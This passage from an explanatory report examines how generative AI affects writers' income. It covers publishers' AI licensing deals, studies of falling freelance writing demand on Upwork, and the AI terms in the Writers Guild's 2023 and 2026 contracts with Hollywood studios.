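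The Times took in $114 million from digital advertising in the second quarter of 2026, up 20.7% from a year earlier. Ziff Davis, another plaintiff, wrote down the value of its health sites by $54.8 million as their advertising revenue fell. Neither figure isolates the effect of AI, but a paper with over 12 million subscribers can withstand a loss of search traffic more easily than a site that depends on advertising.

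### Who gets the license money

Some publishers have sued AI companies for using their work, others have licensed it to them, and the Times has done both. In May 2025 it licensed its articles, recipes and sports coverage to Amazon. The deal lets Amazon train its own models on them and show summaries and short excerpts in products such as Alexa. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon pays $20 million to $25 million a year. The Times spends close to $2 billion a year on its journalism, according to its chief executive, so Amazon's fee covers little more than 1% of that.

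News Corp made a larger deal with OpenAI in May 2024. The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, reported that the deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for using OpenAI's technology. The deal lets OpenAI use current and archived articles from News Corp's newspapers to answer questions and improve its products.

In both deals the AI company pays the publisher. A newspaper normally owns what its staff write, so reporters have no automatic right to a share of the money, and neither publisher announced one. A freelancer's claim depends on which rights they signed over. Reporters may still benefit if the money preserves their jobs, but the announced terms don't require the publishers to spend it that way.

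Book authors more often keep their copyrights, so in November 2024 HarperCollins asked some of them for permission to license their older nonfiction titles for AI training. Bloomberg identified the buyer as Microsoft. The price was $5,000 per title for three years, split equally between author and publisher, which gave each author who accepted $2,500, or about $830 a year. The Authors Guild thought that half was too much for the publisher to keep.

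The HarperCollins license also limited the model to repeating 200 consecutive words or 5% of a book's text. This restricts verbatim copying, but the model could still produce new text that people read instead of the book.

Prices like these depend partly on the risk of losing in court. If training is fair use, a company can follow Alsup's ruling, buy a book for $20 and scan it, so it has little reason to pay $5,000. Publishers could still sell real-time and paywalled content, which the Justice Department mentions, and perhaps the right to display excerpts. News publishers have plenty of this to sell, but a novelist whose books are already in the shops has much less.

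A win for the publishers would let every rights holder sell licenses for AI training, and PPC Land expects it to effectively set a minimum price. The Justice Department warns that only the largest technology companies might then be able to afford training, which would leave writers with fewer buyers. A single novelist would still have little power to demand a higher price, because an AI company that couldn't reach a deal with her could train on another writer's novels.

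## Freelance writers and the Hollywood contracts of 2023 and 2026

Novelists own books that AI companies might want to license, but people who write product descriptions, blog posts or television scripts by the job depend on getting hired again. Most of them negotiate alone, and US antitrust law generally forbids freelancers from agreeing on prices. Hollywood screenwriters are an exception because their union negotiates the contract under which studios hire them.

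### Freelancers after ChatGPT

On platforms such as Upwork, clients hire freelancers for small tasks and can stop at any time, so a fall in demand shows up there early. Economists have mostly studied this fall with a method called difference-in-differences. They compare writing with work that ChatGPT affected less, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and attribute any new gap between the two to ChatGPT.

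Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. After ChatGPT's release, those who offered writing, proofreading or copyediting got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less, relative to freelancers in other occupations. The average freelancer made only about $200 a month on the platform, so 5.2% is about $10. But the chance that a writer would start a new job in a given month fell by about a tenth.

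Experience and a good record did not protect freelancers. Hui and colleagues compared freelancers by past earnings, number of jobs, success rate and hourly rate, and found some signs that the top ones lost more than the rest, although many of these estimates were too noisy to rely on. The top freelancers may have lost more because they charged more and did not cut their prices much when a cheap substitute appeared.

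Other researchers counted job posts and found a much larger drop. In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) found that posts for writing and coding fell 21% within eight months, relative to posts for more manual work. The drop for writing alone was about 30%, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*.

A 30% drop in posts is consistent with a 2% drop in jobs per freelancer if enough freelancers leave. Suppose 100 writers share 100 jobs, then 30 jobs disappear and 28 writers close their accounts. The remaining 72 writers share 70 jobs, only 3% fewer each. Hui and colleagues could see only freelancers who still had active profiles in April 2023, so their figures may miss the people who lost most. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of this research, describes another study in which writing and translation jobs and active freelancers both declined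 in number, with jobs falling faster.

In *Winners and losers of generative AI* (2025), Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues sorted more than three million job posts from an unnamed platform into 116 groups by skill. By September 2023, posts for skills that a language model could replace, such as writing and translation, had fallen 25% relative to posts for unaffected work. The actual number of posts fell only 7%, and most of the gap opened because demand for other work was growing. Jobs of one to three weeks accounted for most of the decline, and posts for companies' "About Us" pages fell most, by 59%. Demand for experienced freelancers fell about as much as demand for novices.

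### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

All these data end in 2023, when the models were far weaker than they are now. The newest figures come from OpenAI and Upwork themselves. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) reports that content writing's share of Upwork posts fell by nearly a third in a year, from 1.84% in the first half of 2025 to 1.27% in the first half of 2026. Between early 2023 and early 2025, content-writing posts had already fallen at more than twice the rate of Upwork posts overall.

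By contrast, content writing accounted for 14.5% of a sample of ChatGPT conversations. Chin and colleagues suggest that people may now draft for themselves the blog posts and marketing copy they would once have commissioned, but do not claim to have proved it. Upwork has little reason to exaggerate a decline in its own market, which makes the numbers more credible.

Writers who might hope to earn a living by working on AI text instead will find little encouragement in the same data. Generated written content made up a smaller share of the AI-related work on Upwork in 2025 than in 2023. Clients increasingly wanted videos, marketing campaigns and software that uses AI.

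Companies' payment records also show a shift from freelancers to AI. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) examines companies that had hired through freelance platforms in early 2022, using data from Ramp, an expense-management firm. The platforms' share of these companies' spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share spent on OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. The companies that had relied most on freelancers spent only three cents more on AI for every dollar they cut from the platforms.

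That ratio probably makes replacing freelancers with AI look cheaper than it is. Stevens selected companies that were using freelancers in 2022, and some of them would have stopped anyway when their projects ended. The records also don't include the wages of employees who now do the work with AI, and they cover programming and design as well as writing.

None of these studies tracks a writer's whole income. A client who likes a freelancer may start paying her directly, or she may find a staff job or new clients elsewhere. In each case her work disappears from the platform's data although she has lost no income. Hui and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that few freelancers use several platforms and that online and offline hiring rarely replace each other, but that research dates from 2017. The studies establish fairly well that demand for short, routine writing on these platforms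 has fallen, and by more than demand for most other work.

### The AI terms of 2023

The Minimum Basic Agreement (MBA), which the Writers Guild of America (WGA, or the Guild) negotiates with the Hollywood studios, sets minimum pay and terms for film and television writers. Guild members struck for 148 days in 2023 over pay, AI and other issues, and could return to work on September 27, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2023). *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023) explains that writers feared studios would generate first drafts with AI and hire people only to revise them, which pays much less than writing a script.

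The text that WGA (2023) published deals with this in a new Article 72:

- AI is not a writer. Text that it produces is therefore not "literary material", the contract's term for the writing it covers.
- Generated text cannot reduce a writer's pay or credit. If a studio gives a writer unpublished generated text to work from, the text does not count as "assigned material" when they work out the fee, or as "source material" when they decide the credit. It also can't cost the writer "separated rights", which include payments for sequels and normally go to the author of an original story.
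- The studio must tell the writer that the text is generated.
- A studio cannot require a writer to use a program such as ChatGPT to write a script. It can require other AI tools, for instance one that checks for plagiarism.
- A writer may use AI if the studio consents, and the result then counts as the writer's own literary material. The studio can refuse, for example because AI text might weaken its copyright.
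- The two sides left the dispute over training open. Writers and the Guild kept the right to argue that nobody may train AI on scripts without permission.

Studios also agreed to meet the Guild at least twice a year, if it asks, to discuss how they use AI.

Suppose a studio generates a complete screenplay and hires a writer to rewrite it. The minimum fees, in invented round numbers, are $100,000 for a screenplay, another $10,000 if the writer starts without assigned material, and $35,000 for a rewrite. Although the writer is revising a draft, under the contract they count as the screenplay's first author, because the generated draft is neither literary material nor assigned material. The studio therefore owes at least $110,000. If it then hires a second writer to revise the result, it owes that person only $35,000, because the first writer's screenplay counts as an earlier script.

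The studio would have owed the first writer the same $110,000 if it had not generated a draft, so generating one does not reduce the minimum fee. The studio might still save on later revisions, or offer less above the minimum than it otherwise would have.

The rule on pay and credit also has a gap, because it applies only to generated text that nobody has published or exploited before. Studios promised not to publish such text just to avoid the rule. But the rule would apparently not apply if a studio bought the film rights to a generated novel that a stranger was already selling on Amazon.

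LAist's *Writers say AI terms in WGA deal set guardrails for the industry* reported that writers called the terms a big win. It also described the deal as barring studios from using AI to write or rewrite scripts, which goes further than the contract does. Article 72 doesn't stop a studio from generating as many drafts as it likes, but a studio that hires a writer to work on one can't pay the writer less because AI produced it.

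Studios do not seem to have used language models much for scripts. In 2025 the Guild's magazine, Written By, reported that the Guild had met with every major studio and had seen no evidence that they were generating scripts or giving writers generated material. The Guild has an incentive to publicize violations, but it depends on what studios and members tell it. The contract may be only part of the reason, since studios also want scripts whose copyright is secure.

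### The 2026 agreement

The next round of talks took less than a month, according to *Hollywood studios reach a tentative agreement with writers union* (Ulaby, 2026). The new MBA runs from May 2, 2026 to May 1, 2030, and keeps all the AI terms of 2023. It also requires a studio to notify the Guild in writing if the studio sells a license to train AI on scripts covered by the contract. If the Guild asks, the studio must meet to discuss the license, "including remuneration, if any".

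In the text that WGA (2026) published, this duty applies only when an unaffiliated company pays the studio and the AI system is commercial, open to the public and meant to create new material. Amazon owns a film studio and also develops AI models, so it could apparently train them on its own scripts without notifying anyone. The clause also doesn't cover AI companies that copy scripts without a license.

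The contract entitles the Guild only to raise the subject of payment to writers in a meeting, although WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide for members, gives the impression that the notice must mention any such payment.

The Guild wants writers to get a share of the money when studios license scripts for AI training. John Rogers, who co-chairs its AI committee, told Written By that the Guild's contracts have long included payment for the reuse of writers' work. On that principle, a studio that sells scripts as training data should pay the people who wrote them. The Gentle Light, an anonymous news digest, reported that the studios resisted any set payment for AI licensing. An anonymous report is weak evidence about the talks, but the contract contains no such payment. Studios usually own the copyright in the scripts they commission, so a screenwriter can't simply refuse the license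 the way HarperCollins authors could when their publisher offered them half of a training fee.

The Guild defends the deal largely on grounds other than AI. Michele Mulroney, president of WGA West, said writers had won the contract despite a shrinking industry and soaring healthcare costs. The studios will add a projected $280 million to the health fund, and minimum pay will rise by 10.5% over four years. WGA (2026) reported that 90.38% of the members who voted approved the contract.

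The notice requirement also has some value by itself, because writers might otherwise never learn that a studio had sold their scripts for training. The law firm Jackson Lewis describes the Guild's approach as transparency and monitoring. Information about licenses and their prices could help the Guild demand payment in the next contract.

Critics think the Guild got too little. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the summary fairly light on AI and said licensing scripts would become only "slightly more onerous" for studios. The World Socialist Web Site's *Why the Hollywood unions actually "didn't put up a fight" this year* (2026) called the writers' and actors' contracts a betrayal by union leaders, though it objected to the deals as a whole.

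The A.V. Club's description of the training provision seems about right. A studio can send the notice, attend the meeting, offer nothing and keep the whole fee. The contract's longer term is also a drawback, because the Guild may have to wait until 2030 to bargain again over a technology that has changed enormously since 2023.

The Guild has also looked for protection outside the contract. In October 2026 it joined two briefs supporting the publishers in the New York Times case against OpenAI. *Writers Guild East Inks Deal With AI-Shielding Software Company* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the Guild's eastern branch also began to offer members free software that makes a script unreadable to most AI models but not to people. The software might protect new scripts that writers send to producers and agents, but it can't remove old ones from existing training data.

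### Pay for a job and the number of jobs

The AI terms protect what a writer earns on a job, but they don't require studios to hire writers. If the studio in the earlier example commissions ten screenplays one year and six the next, its minimum payments to first writers fall from $1.1 million to $660,000. Each of the six writers gets full pay and credit, and the studio has broken none of the AI terms, whether it cut back because of AI or because its last few films lost money.

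Unions can bargain over the number of jobs to some extent, but they cannot make a studio produce shows it expects to lose money on. The 2026 MBA extends a staffing rule to more streaming and pay-television series, according to WGA's summary of the deal. The rule requires studios to employ two writers during production in addition to the showrunner, who runs the series, but it helps only if a studio decides to make the series. The directors' union went a little further. Its own 2026 contract includes measures to increase television jobs, according to Fuster (2026) in *DGA Unveils New Labor Contract Details*. Studio executives were also due to lobby in Washington for a federal tax credit.

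Hollywood has fewer writing jobs than it used to, but there is little evidence that AI is the cause. In its summary of the 2026 deal, the Guild blames the job losses, which have strained the health fund, on an "industry contraction" that it does not link to AI. Techdirt reported that the Guild sued in July 2026 over Paramount's planned merger with Warner Bros., arguing that a company with fewer competitors would produce less and pay writers less. The Guild also believed that studios were not generating scripts in 2025. If that is right, generated scripts can't explain the jobs lost by then.

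Freelancers on Upwork, who have no such contract, have also lost work, and AI looks like a much more likely cause in their case. The contract may not explain the difference, because studios would probably have been slower to replace writers anyway. A model can write an "About Us" page in seconds, but a studio that films a bad script may lose millions. The contract will face a harder test if generated scripts become good enough to film with little revision, because Article 72 would not require a studio that needed no rewrite to hire a writer.
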